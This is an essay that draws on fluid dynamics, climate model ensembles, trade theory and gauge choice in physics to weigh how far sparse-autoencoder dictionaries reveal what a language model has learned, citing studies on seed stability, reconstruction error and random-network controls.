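Pulvirenti and Simonella (2026) explain in *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems* that a "point" in a continuous fluid model stands for a small region containing many particles. The velocity at that point is an average over the region. A cube of water a thousandth of a millimetre wide holds about 33 billion molecules, so its averages hardly fluctuate. A cube one nanometre wide (a millionth of a millimetre) holds about 33, so a single molecule entering or leaving changes its density by 3%.

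The molecular model also explains water's viscosity. Where a fast layer meets a slow one, the molecules jostle each other and transfer momentum to the slower layer. Momentum therefore spreads through water much as a dye does, at a rate given by the viscosity divided by the density.

### When the continuous model holds

The continuous model works when a flow changes over much longer distances and times than the molecules' own motion. Kavokine, Netz and Bocquet (2020), in *Fluids at the Nanoscale*, use this condition to estimate the narrowest channel in which water still has a definite viscosity. Momentum takes a time of about L²/ν to spread across a channel of width L, where ν is the viscosity divided by the density (10⁻⁶ square metres per second for water). This has to be longer than the time τ in which a water molecule moves by its own size, about 10⁻¹² seconds. Setting the two times equal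 gives the smallest width:

ℓ = √(ντ) = √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹²) m = 10⁻⁹ m

The length ℓ is one nanometre, or about three water molecules side by side. A pipe one centimetre wide is ten million times as wide as that. Momentum takes about 100 seconds to spread across the pipe, which is 10¹⁴ times the molecular time, so an engineer calculating the flow can ignore individual molecules.

Experiments agree with the estimate. *Nanofluidics, from bulk to interfaces* (Bocquet and Charlaix, 2009) reports that water between two surfaces keeps its ordinary viscosity until the gap narrows to one or two nanometres. Simulations show that water flows much faster than the continuous model predicts in tubes so narrow that the molecules have to move in single file. The limit differs between properties, because the diffusion rate of individual molecules is more sensitive to confinement than viscosity is.

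In a gas, the molecules are far apart, and the relevant length is the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. The Knudsen number, Kn, is the mean free path divided by the radius of the channel. The mean free path in ordinary air is about 68 nanometres, so Kn is about 0.000014 in a tube with a radius of five millimetres. In a channel with a radius of five nanometres, Kn is about 14, and the molecules hit the walls much more often than they hit each other.

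The two models predict very different flows. In the continuous model, the flow through a long tube is proportional to the fourth power of the radius and inversely proportional to the viscosity. In Knudsen's formula, which treats the gas as molecules bouncing between the walls, the flow is proportional to the third power of the radius and does not depend on viscosity. The ratio of Knudsen's flow to the continuous model's is about 6.8 × Kn. For the five-nanometre channel, Knudsen's formula gives more than 90 times as much flow as the continuous model and is more accurate. For the one-centimetre tube, Knudsen's formula gives a flow more than 10,000 times too small.

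Physicists can also calculate how the continuous model begins to fail. The usual pipe formula assumes that the fluid next to the wall stands still. If it slips, the flow increases by the fraction 4b/R, where R is the radius and b, the slip length, measures how easily the fluid slips. For a gas, b is usually close to the mean free path, so the actual flow exceeds the formula's result by a fraction of about 4 × Kn. That is about 0.005% in the one-centimetre tube and 4% when Kn is 0.01. The value of Kn at which the formula needs correcting depends on how much error one can accept. *Theory and Modeling of Transport for Simple Fluids in Nanoporous Materials* (2024) applies a correction from 0.01 upwards, whereas *Knudsen Diffusion in Silicon Nanochannels* (2008) treats the uncorrected formula as valid up to 0.1.

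The silicon experiment also shows that either model can fit the same gas in the same channel, depending on the pressure. The researchers varied the pressure from 0.01 to 100 millibars and timed how quickly it evened out. Lowering the pressure lengthens the mean free path, and this alone made the gas behave like separate molecules instead of a continuous fluid.

### How much physicists have proved

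In *Hilbert's sixth problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) proved that, for a thin gas of colliding spheres, the fluid equations follow from Newton's laws. They first derived the Boltzmann equation, which describes how many particles have each position and velocity. When collisions are frequent, the velocities near each point settle into a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on the local density, average velocity and temperature. These three quantities then obey the fluid equations.

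The proof bounds the error. Let δ be the mean free path divided by the size of the container. In the theorem for slow flows, the part of the solution that describes the flow has size δ, and the error is at most a constant times δ^(3/2). The relative error is therefore at most a constant times √δ, so a mean free path a hundred times shorter makes this bound ten times smaller.

This is a result about a limit, and engineers can't use it to calculate the error for a particular pipe. It requires particles far smaller, relative to their container, than the molecules of any real gas. It also doesn't cover liquid water. Pulvirenti and Simonella point out that this route leads only to the equations for a perfect gas, in which the forces between molecules don't affect the pressure. Those forces do affect the pressure in a dense fluid, and mathematicians have not yet derived the fluid equations for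 that case from Newton's laws alone. The main difficulty is proving that the molecules in each small region reach equilibrium.

Bocquet and Charlaix likewise knew of no "firmly grounded argument" for why the continuous model works for water down to one nanometre. So physicists have a good estimate of where the model fails for water, supported by experiments and simulations but not by a proof.

### Relational properties and dispositions

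Chakravartty uses the water models to ask whether perspectivism, the view Giere defended and Morrison attacked, threatens realism. By a perspectival fact he means something that is true only relative to a perspective. He then separates two readings of perspectivism:

- **P1:** We know only perspectival facts, because any other facts are beyond our reach.
- **P2:** We know only perspectival facts, because there are no others.

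On the second reading, water itself would be both continuous and made of separate particles, and Chakravartty doubts that this even makes sense. The first reading is more plausible, because scientists do use both models and might seem unable to get beyond them.

His answer builds on Alexander Rueger's 2005 proposal that the two models describe relational properties, meaning how the water looks from a given perspective. The models seem to conflict because each appears to describe an intrinsic property, one that water has regardless of its relations to anything else. Similarly, a friend can look tall across a table and small from the far end of a street. Those two appearances don't contradict each other, and it is true wherever one stands that the friend looks small from the far end of the street.

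Chakravartty thinks this is a step in the right direction but somewhat vague. He prefers to speak of dispositions, tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Salt, for example, dissolves in water, but not if the water is already saturated or in a strong enough electromagnetic field. Salt has one stable disposition that shows itself only in some conditions, so these different behaviors don't make it both soluble and insoluble. Unlike Rueger, Chakravartty usually regards such properties as intrinsic, even though we learn about them from how things interact.

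Chemists can also explain salt's behaviour by the structure of the molecules and the forces between them. Chakravartty calls these underlying facts categorical, but he thinks we can know about a disposition without them. Physicists knew that light produces wave-like effects in some experiments before they could explain why, and knowing this did not depend on accepting a particular theory of light. The question "What is water?" can therefore have several true answers, one of which is that it behaves like a continuous medium in some conditions and not in others.

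Massimi (2012) replied in *Scientific Perspectivism and its foes* that Chakravartty's account does not explain how we know about dispositions. A realist might say we should believe in electric charge because it explains why our instruments work. But if the realist trusts the instruments because they detect charge, the argument is circular. This objection supports her view that justification, unlike truth, depends on a perspective. The objection is stronger against claims about hidden properties than against claims about behaviour. When J. J. Thomson bent cathode rays with a magnet in 1897, one could doubt that the rays consisted of charged particles and still accept that the magnet had bent them.

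Chakravartty's appeal to dispositions removes the contradiction between the water models by changing what they claim. "Water is continuous" becomes "water behaves like a continuous medium in channels wider than about a nanometre". The new claim is true, whereas the original is false because water consists of molecules. But an instrumentalist could accept the new claim too, and even a badly mistaken model can be restated this way. Planets tend to appear roughly where Ptolemy's system of circles puts them, although the circles don't exist. On its own, his proposal would preserve little of the continuous model beyond its predictions.

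The continuous-fluid model describes real properties of water, even though water is made of molecules. Its velocities are averages over real molecules, and its viscosity is a real rate at which momentum spreads. But we know this from molecular physics, which explains why the averages obey simple equations and when they stop doing so.

*Perspectival realism and incompatible models* (Rueger, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that perspectivists can remain realists only by relying on relations between models. These relations are usually limits, where one model turns into another as some quantity, such as the Knudsen number for a gas, goes to zero. Rueger had already argued in *Idealized and perspectival representations* (2014) that physicists take such limits for different purposes, and that only some of the results should count as idealisations, while the rest are better called perspectives.

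The water models are a poor precedent for treating two models of one system as equally good, because the molecular model explains why the continuous one works, but not vice versa.

### What full access to a network settles

Nobody can record the position of every molecule in a glass of water, and calculations of heavy nuclei are still approximate. But a researcher who has a network's weights can read every weight and activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged. The weights correspond to Chakravartty's categorical facts, because they determine how the network responds to every possible input.

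This makes it easy to establish facts about dispositions. Suppose a dictionary contains a direction d, of length 1, that seems to matter for answering in French. To remove that direction, a researcher replaces the activation h with h − (h·d)d, where h·d measures how far h extends along d. To amplify it, they add a multiple of d. They then run the later layers and see what the network does. This calculation doesn't use the dictionary, so someone who prefers a dictionary without d has to accept the result too. Massimi's worry about circular justification is also a weak objection here, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

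Researchers do need to state exactly what they changed. Take the activation (1, 1) again, with a dictionary that contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal. If one SAE represents the activation as the sum of the first two directions, deleting the feature (1, 0) leaves (0, 1). If another SAE uses only the diagonal, the feature (1, 0) is inactive, and deleting it changes nothing. Two teams could report different results from deleting "the same feature". Stating which vector each team subtracted from the activation resolves the disagreement.

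Facts like these are compatible, as the facts about salt are. Removing a direction may change the answer to one prompt and not to another, and both results are true of the network. But these results don't show that the dictionary lists the variables the network uses. Even a direction chosen at random will usually affect the output if a researcher amplifies it enough, so researchers can make true statements of this kind using any dictionary.

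A list of what each feature does alone is also an incomplete guide to what a network will do when several features change together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes how researchers steered a model's answers to exam questions by changing several features at once. When they predicted the combined effect by adding up the individual effects, their measure of what remained unexplained was 0.64. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features reduced it to 0.39.

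### The error a dictionary leaves behind

For the continuous model, physicists know which quantity has to be small. For a dictionary, the obvious candidate is the reconstruction error. The approximation h ≈ Fa becomes exact if we add the part that the dictionary misses:

h = Fa + e

Researchers can calculate the error e for any input, but they can't judge from its size how much it affects the output. If e is small, its effect on an output is roughly g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ, where each g is the output's sensitivity to one number in the activation. For example, if an activation has two numbers and the later layers respond only to the first, an error of (0.5, 0) affects the output but an equally large error of (0, 0.5) does not. The sensitivities also change from one input to the next.

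With full access to the network, a researcher can measure the effect directly by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and running the rest of the network. *SharedSAE* (2026) scores the result on a scale where 1 means the model predicts the next token as well as before, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than using the average activation every time. This measurement is useful, but a researcher can make it only after running the network, whereas an engineer can calculate the Knudsen number from the pressure and the channel width before any gas flows.

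Reducing the reconstruction error usually helps preserve the language model's ability to predict text. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a new SAE design with 51 existing SAEs on Pythia 160M, at nearly equal sparsity. The new design had a lower reconstruction error in 47 cases. It also did better in 69 of 102 comparisons on two related measures of how well the language model still predicted text, equally well in 23 and worse in 10.

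The relationship nearly vanishes when researchers want to predict what changing several features will do. In October 2026, *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* compared six SAEs trained on the same part of Gemma-3 1B, a small Google language model, using three tasks: copying, making verbs agree with their subjects, and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare each prompt's reconstruction error with two kinds of mistake, predicting an effect in the wrong direction and choosing the wrong features to change. A rank correlation is 0 when there is no consistent trend and 1 when the two quantities always rise together.

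| Task | Reconstruction error and wrong direction | Reconstruction error and wrong choice | Failure to add up and wrong direction | Failure to add up and wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | −0.080 | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.005 | 0.430 | 0.235 |
| Indirect object | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.396 | 0.199 |

Reconstruction error was almost useless as a warning of either mistake. The last two columns use a different score, which measures how far the sum of the features' individual effects is from their combined effect. That score was a better warning, but still a weak one, and researchers have to run the network with features changed to calculate it. The comparison covers only one place in one small model, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

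A low reconstruction error can mislead when a single very large component dominates the activations. Suppose this component accounts for 95% of the variation. An SAE that reproduces it perfectly but loses 60% of the remaining variation still captures 97% overall. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that accurate reconstruction of such a component can hide substantial errors in the rest of the activation. Tests that delete features can mislead in the same way, because the features that do the most damage when removed are often those that rebuild the large component, and these tend to depend on the seed. Handling the component separately made the top-ranked features more reproducible in the affected models.

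Some theory of the error exists. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a guarantee about simple predictors that researchers train to read information from activations, when they train one predictor on the original activations and another on the reconstructions. The guarantee expressly excludes the network's later layers, which determine what the network does. These layers were trained on the original activations and aren't retrained when a reconstruction replaces the activations.

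A larger dictionary does not adequately replace the missing theory, since even the 16 million features used on GPT-4 left damaging errors. There is also no known quantity, like the Knudsen number, for which the dictionary learned from one random seed becomes the dictionary learned from another as the quantity approaches zero.

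## Climate ensembles and trade models that answer one question together

Dozens of climate models give different estimates of how much the Earth will warm, and economists explain the same trade flows with theories that give different reasons why countries trade. Because the models in each field address the same question, researchers can't keep them apart by using each for what it does well, as physicists often can. They look for what the conflicting models have in common, and interpretability researchers can do the same with several dictionaries for one network.

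### How a climate ensemble works

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Scientists run many versions of the calculation and call the collection an ensemble.

Some runs differ only in their initial conditions. Small differences in the weather grow, so two such runs soon have storms in different places, and averaging many runs separates the effect of greenhouse gases from chance variation in the weather. Other runs differ in their parameters, the numbers used to represent processes too small for the model's grid cells, such as the formation of cloud droplets. Scientists also compare models from different institutes, which may use different equations for clouds, ice or vegetation. The spread in results across parameter values and across models reflects what scientists don't know about the climate.

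That spread can be large. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays there. It ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C across the generation of models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessed in 2021. These models all estimate the same quantity for the same planet, so at most a few of them can be nearly right.

Climate models all predict that the planet will warm. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked whether agreement among today's models on an interesting claim about the future climate makes the claim likely to be true, should make scientists much more confident in it, or makes their evidence for it more secure. She found that none of these follows from the arguments she examined. Her conclusion is only about what agreement adds, and the physics of greenhouse gases also gives scientists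 reason to expect warming.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows how much agreement can add when errors are independent. If 11 independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 voters this rises to about 98%. But if everyone copies one voter, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however many people vote. Climate models fall between these two cases because modellers borrow code and equations from one another. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, averaging n models reduces the error only as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.3, averaging thirty models therefore helps about as much as averaging three independent ones.

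Dethier attributes the problem to relying on agreement, not to the models, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative. Agreement is a crude summary because it ignores how the estimates are distributed. If ten estimates of climate sensitivity all lie between 2 and 5°C, they agree on that range whether they cluster around 3°C or spread evenly across it, but only clustered estimates would support a narrower range of 2.5 to 4°C.

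Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, describes how climate scientists are moving away from "model democracy", which gives every state-of-the-art model's projection equal weight, and towards weighting models by how well they suit the question. She also discusses the record of past temperatures, where agreement is much stronger evidence than it is among model projections. Research teams correct old thermometer readings in different ways, and where there are no readings, some estimate the missing values and others leave gaps. The teams still consistently find that the Earth has warmed by about 1°C since the late nineteenth century.

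Parker explains why this agreement matters using Jonah Schupbach's account, in which a new result adds support if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. For example, if the warming came from the way one team filled gaps in its data, a team that leaves the gaps empty should not find it. The number of results therefore matters less than which rival explanations they rule out.

### Three accounts of why countries trade

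An ensemble can help scientists judge how likely a result is, but Lisciandra and Korbmacher point out that this doesn't explain why the result holds. They argue that inconsistent models can sometimes also jointly explain a result, and they use international trade as their example.

In David Ricardo's theory, countries trade because their technologies differ. Suppose workers at home need one hour to make a roll of cloth and two hours to make a barrel of wine, while workers abroad need six hours for the cloth and three for the wine. The home country is faster at both. But it gives up half a barrel of wine to make a roll of cloth, while the foreign country gives up two barrels. If they exchange one roll for one barrel, the home country gets its wine for one hour's work instead of two, and the foreign country gets its cloth for three hours' work instead of six.

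The Heckscher–Ohlin theory assumes that all countries have the same technology and explains trade by their different supplies of labour, land and capital. It predicts that a country with many workers and little capital exports goods that take a lot of labour to make.

In theories of specialisation, even identical countries can gain from trade. Making more of a product lowers its average cost, so both countries can benefit if each makes different varieties and sells them in both markets. This explains why similar countries trade so many similar goods, which is hard to explain with the other theories.

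As complete models of one economy, these theories make contradictory assumptions about whether technology differs between countries and whether larger production lowers average costs. But the mechanisms they describe can operate at the same time. The economist Paul Krugman thinks that gains from large-scale production mattered even in periods when comparative advantage (the relative efficiency in Ricardo's example) dominated trade.

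### One equation from rival theories

In 1962 Jan Tinbergen modelled trade by analogy with gravity. In his equation, trade between two countries is proportional to the product of the sizes of their economies and falls with the distance between them. The equation was successful in practice. In 1991, economists used it to predict, with surprising accuracy, how European trade would change after the fall of the Iron Curtain. But it predicted far too much trade between US states and nearby Canadian provinces. Anderson and van Wincoop addressed this problem in 2003 with the structural gravity equation:

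Xᵢⱼ = (XᵢXⱼ/W) × (dᵢⱼ/(ΠᵢPⱼ))^(1 − σ)

Here Xᵢⱼ is the value of the goods that country i sells to country j, Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the sizes of the two economies, and W is the size of the world economy. The "distance" dᵢⱼ stands for everything that makes trade between the two costly, including a border. The number σ measures how readily buyers switch between goods from different countries. It is greater than 1, so the exponent is negative and trade falls as costs rise.

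The other two terms measure how hard it is for i to sell to the world as a whole (Πᵢ) and for the world as a whole to sell to j (Pⱼ). They depend on each other through two sums over all countries:

Πᵢ^(1 − σ) = Σⱼ (dᵢⱼ/Pⱼ)^(1 − σ) × Xⱼ/W

Pⱼ^(1 − σ) = Σᵢ (dᵢⱼ/Πᵢ)^(1 − σ) × Xᵢ/W

Because of these terms, trade between two places depends on their trade costs relative to the costs of trading with everyone else. If every trade cost doubles, including the costs of trade within countries, ΠᵢPⱼ also doubles and trade doesn't change. A Canadian province faces a costly border with most of its potential customers, so it trades more with other provinces than the simple gravity model predicts. Once Anderson and van Wincoop allowed for this, they estimated that the border reduces trade by around 20 to 50%.

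Their derivation starts from demand. Buyers like variety and treat goods from different places as imperfect substitutes. Eaton and Kortum's model of 2002 starts from supply and follows Ricardo. Each country's efficiency at making each good is partly random, and buyers choose the cheapest supplier. A number θ describes how much efficiency varies between goods, with a larger θ meaning less variation. Despite this difference, both models lead to the same rule for how country j divides its spending:

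Xᵢⱼ = Xⱼ × Sᵢdᵢⱼ^(−ε)/(S₁d₁ⱼ^(−ε) + S₂d₂ⱼ^(−ε) + …)

Sᵢ measures how competitive country i's goods are before trade costs. The exponent ε is σ − 1 in the demand model and θ in the supply model. Each country's sales, including those at home, must add up to its output. This condition fixes every Sᵢ, and substituting the results gives the structural gravity equation in both models.

Deardorff also derived gravity equations consistent with the Heckscher–Ohlin theory. Lisciandra and Korbmacher classify Anderson and van Wincoop's model as a specialisation model, but it assumes only that each region makes different goods, whatever the reason. It therefore conflicts less with Ricardo's theory than a theory of large-scale production does.

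### What the shared structure explains

Philosophers call a result robust if it holds across models that make different assumptions. Michael Weisberg gives robust theorems this form: "Ceteris paribus, if [common causal structure] obtains, then [robust property] will obtain." (*Ceteris paribus* means "other things being equal".) Weisberg had in mind models that share a core mechanism, which the trade models don't, so Lisciandra and Korbmacher extend the idea to "peripheral" structure, which the models share even though they reach it through different mechanisms. In their view, the gravity structure provides the explanation that the models have in common.

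One example is a result by Arkolakis and colleagues. In a large class of trade models, a country that lost all its trade would lose the fraction 1 − λ^(1/ε) of its real income, where λ is the share of its spending that goes to its own goods and ε measures how strongly imports respond to trade costs. With λ = 0.93 and ε = 5, the loss is about 1.4%, whichever model in the class is correct.

This explains how trade responds to costs, but not why countries trade. As Deardorff noted, the success of the gravity equation doesn't favour any of the theories that imply it. The theories also give ε different meanings. If tastes changed so that buyers switched more readily between countries' goods, ε would rise in the demand model but not in the supply model. The shared equation is therefore safe for predicting the effects of a new tariff, but less safe when the change might affect ε itself.

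Lisciandra and Korbmacher connect the models to each other, but leave open whether what the models share is true. Collin Rice proposes a connection between the models and the real system in *Understanding Perspectivism* (2020), edited by Massimi and McCoy. Rice relies on universality, which means that systems with very different parts can behave alike on a large scale. For instance, near a critical temperature, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks according to the same power law as the magnetisation of certain magnets. Such systems form a universality class. Rice suggests that a real system can belong to several overlapping classes, and that conflicting models can each belong to one of these classes.

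This would explain how a model with the wrong parts can get a behaviour right, but someone has to show that the details don't matter to that behaviour. Nobody has shown this for dictionaries, although physicists can show it for critical points.

### Dictionaries as an ensemble

SAEs trained with different seeds resemble runs of one climate model from different initial conditions. The Earth's weather depends on its starting state, so the spread between climate runs describes something about the Earth. But an SAE's seed has no counterpart in the network, which was finished before the SAE's training began, so the spread between seeds shows how far the method falls short of determining a single answer.

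Agreement on single features depends on the size of the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when the dictionary had 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768 (the largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active features). *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match rate of 93.3% across five seeds for a dictionary of 15 features. This high agreement is no evidence that the network has 15 features, because coarse descriptions are easier to agree on. Climate models likewise agree more readily on warming than on its amount.

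Subspaces are a better candidate, since they can recur when single features do not. They also allow a small robust theorem. If a group of features in one dictionary spans exactly the same subspace as a group in another, then removing the part of an activation that lies in that subspace is the same operation with either dictionary, so the network must respond in the same way. Like the gravity equation, this result doesn't depend on which rival description one starts from. In real SAEs the subspaces match only approximately, so researchers would have to check how much the response differs.

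Dictionaries might also agree on the effects of interventions, but this is weak evidence for any of them, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, but for some they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. They tested whether swapping feature activations between "Paris" and "Tokyo" could make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and those with random directions 0.57 to 0.62.

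A third kind of SAE, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points, reached 0.78. These SAEs still had room to learn, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that vector. The result for fully random directions is therefore more telling. The test searches for the best set of features to swap, and with 73,728 to choose from, it can assemble a fairly good edit from directions that mean nothing individually.

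### Whether the runs are independent

The main objection to treating dictionaries as an ensemble is that the runs are not independent. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 differed only in their initial weights. They had the same design and training objective, and were trained on the same activations in the same order. By Schupbach's standard, their agreement rules out the explanation that a feature is an accident of one starting point, but the design, the data or the training objective could still have produced the feature, and training more seeds would not rule that out.

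Agreement is also easy to get without learning anything. A method that always returned the network's individual neurons as its features would produce perfect agreement. Among the SAEs on GPT-2, allowing 80 active features per input instead of 32 raised the share of variance reconstructed from 86% to 90% but lowered the share of stable features from 62% to 50%, so choosing settings by agreement alone would have selected the less accurate SAE.

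Using different designs helps, but they can all miss the same things. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four captured about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. They found mainly the most common features, so the designs would largely have missed the same rare ones.

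*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that combining results from several seeds can make them more robust but takes more computing. The extra computing is worthwhile if the aim is to remove chance effects of initialisation, but researchers have to change something other than the seed to remove errors that all the runs share.

### Networks that have learned nothing

One informative change is to replace the trained network with an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the activations, and had a language model describe a sample of features. They then measured how well each description identified the tokens that activated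 the feature.

The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the trained network had a clearer advantage in smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained network a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the structure comes from the text, because a random network can preserve structure in its input. If an activation is h = Fa, with few active features, then multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives Wh = (WF)a. The feature directions change from F to WF, but the feature activations a stay the same, so they are just as sparse. An SAE trained on Wh can therefore find features that describe the text but reveal nothing the network has learned.

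Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, they mostly kept responding to one token or a few. The study concludes that good average scores don't show that SAEs learn something from trained networks, but it doesn't claim that they learn nothing.

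Later experiments used stricter tests. The loss of stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2 held across a wide range of matching thresholds. Different runs may have grouped tokens differently, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 features. This could explain why the features were unstable even if they describe tokens, which are the same in every run.

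*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that looks for features in a network's raw dimensions, without training an SAE. None of 175 candidate features passed the test in untrained versions of two models with about 4 billion parameters, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. A separate search for new features found only one across the three models, and it responded to unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The experiment used one random initialization per model.

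These controls answer part of the independence objection. If the SAE's design and the structure of text were enough to produce stable features, the random GPT-2 should have had many too. So the trained GPT-2's stable features depend on something it learned.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds may find the same features and still misdescribe what a network learned. Suppose a network places the days of the week around a circle and works out "three days after Tuesday" by moving along it. Text mentions only seven days, so SAEs from every seed might learn the same seven features, one for each day. None of them would show that the network calculates with positions on a circle. Comparing the network with a random one would not expose the mistake, because the random network has no such circle.

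## Choice of coordinates and gauge in physics

One can describe a position on a circle by an angle or by two distances, one across and one up. The two descriptions may have no numbers in common, but they specify the same position. Physicists constantly change descriptions in this way, for example when they use normal modes or basis sets, which a reader of Lewis Smith's post compared to features. Unlike the rival models of nuclei, water, climate and trade, these descriptions don't contradict each other.

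### One distance in two coordinate systems

Suppose a post stands in a flat field, 3 metres east and 4 metres north of a gate. Its Cartesian coordinates are (3, 4). Polar coordinates give the distance from the gate and the angle from due east, so in polar form the post is at (5, 53.13°). A tree stands at (8, 6), or (10, 36.87°) in polar form. In Cartesian coordinates, Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance d between the post and the tree:

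d² = (8 − 3)² + (6 − 4)² = 29

The distance is about 5.39 metres. Putting the polar numbers into the same formula would add squared metres to squared degrees, which means nothing. Polar coordinates need their own rule:

d² = 5² + 10² − 2 × 5 × 10 × cos(53.13° − 36.87°) = 125 − 96 = 29

The answers agree because the rule changed along with the coordinates. For two points very close together, the rule is dl² = dx² + dy² in Cartesian coordinates and dl² = dr² + r²dθ² in polar coordinates, where dl is the distance and dx, dy, dr and dθ are the small differences in each coordinate (with the angle in radians). Physicists call such a rule a metric. According to notes on metrics from Ohio State University, the metric depends on the coordinate system even when the underlying space is the same.

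Coordinates can also have peculiarities that the space lacks. For example, in polar coordinates centred on the gate, the gate has no definite angle, even though the ground there is ordinary.

### Two maps of the globe

A map projection is also a change of coordinates, from latitude and longitude to positions on paper. Mercator's projection of 1569 preserves angles, which helps navigators because a course with a constant compass bearing is a straight line on the map. Johann Heinrich Lambert's cylindrical projection of 1772 preserves areas. Both show the meridians, which converge towards the poles, as parallel lines, so they stretch east–west distances more and more away from the equator. Mercator's map stretches north–south distances by the same factor, while Lambert's shrinks them by that factor. At 60° north the factor is two.

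At the scale that is correct for the equator, a field one kilometre square at 60° north therefore measures two kilometres by two on Mercator's map, which is the right shape but four times the area. On Lambert's map it is two kilometres wide and half a kilometre high, which is the right area but the wrong shape. If someone reads the maps as flat pictures and measures them with a ruler, both are wrong and they contradict each other.

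The contradiction disappears once each map has the right metric. If s is the stretch factor, which is 2 at this latitude, the metrics are:

Mercator: dl² = (dx² + dy²)/s²

Lambert: dl² = dx²/s² + s²dy²

Both maps now give the field's size as one kilometre by one kilometre. Adding up many short steps gives the length of a longer route. Used this way, either map gives exact distances on a spherical Earth, except at the poles, where these coordinates break down.

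Every flat map needs such a rule. To preserve angles, a map has to stretch the surface equally in all directions at each point. If it also preserves relative areas, the stretch has to be the same at every point, so the map would be a perfect scale copy of the globe's surface. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1827 that this is impossible, because measurements made within a surface determine its curvature. For example, the equator is about 10,000 kilometres from the North Pole along the ground, and about 40,000 kilometres long. On a flat surface, a circle with that radius would be about 63,000 kilometres long.

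Chakravartty uses Mercator's map and the Peters projection, an equal-area map, to illustrate a harmless kind of perspective. We can say that Mercator's map is better for shapes and Peters' for sizes only because land masses have shapes and sizes that don't depend on any map. Greenland looks about as big as Africa on Mercator's map, but nobody concludes that Greenland has one area from Mercator's perspective and another from Peters'.

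### Electromagnetic potentials

Electromagnetism allows a change of description that leaves positions and times alone. At every point in space, the electric field E pushes on charges and the magnetic field B deflects moving ones. Physicists often calculate both fields from two potentials. The scalar potential V, familiar from voltages, is a number at each point, and the vector potential A is an arrow at each point. The formulas are:

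E = −∇V − ∂A/∂t

B = ∇ × A

Here ∇V is the slope of V, ∂A/∂t is the rate at which A changes over time, and ∇ × A, the curl of A, measures how much A circulates around a point.

Because only the slope of V matters, raising V by the same amount everywhere has no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) describes how Michael Faraday tested this by charging and discharging a hollow metal vessel. The potential of the objects inside rose and fell with the vessel's, but nothing happened to them. James Clerk Maxwell called the potential "a mere scientific concept" and contrasted it with temperature, because heating the inside of the vessel would have burnt its contents.

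The full freedom is much larger. Take any smooth function χ of position and time, and change both potentials together:

A → A + ∇χ

V → V − ∂χ/∂t

This is a gauge transformation, and it leaves both fields unchanged. It adds ∇ × ∇χ to the magnetic field. One component of this is ∂/∂x(∂χ/∂y) − ∂/∂y(∂χ/∂x), which is zero because the order of the derivatives doesn't matter, and the other components are zero for the same reason. In the electric field, the change in V adds ∇(∂χ/∂t) and the change in A subtracts ∂(∇χ)/∂t, which is the same quantity, so the two cancel.

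A uniform magnetic field of strength B along the z axis can be described by the vector potential A = (−By/2, Bx/2, 0), whose arrows circle the origin, or by A = (0, Bx, 0), whose arrows are all parallel to the y axis. Adding the gradient of χ = Bxy/2 to the first potential gives the second. The first potential has a centre and the second has a preferred direction in the xy plane, but the magnetic field has neither.

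In the late nineteenth century, Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz rewrote Maxwell's theory without the potentials. Hertz described the vector potential as scaffolding, and by the end of the century most physicists considered the potentials a mathematical convenience.

### Fixing a gauge

Physicists usually fix the gauge when they calculate with potentials, meaning that they add a condition that narrows the choice of potentials. Maxwell argued on physical grounds for the condition now called the Coulomb gauge, ∇·A = 0, which makes A resemble the flow of an incompressible fluid. In this gauge, V at any moment depends on where every charge in the universe is at that moment. George FitzGerald preferred what is now called the Lorenz gauge, in which waves in the potentials travel at the speed of light.

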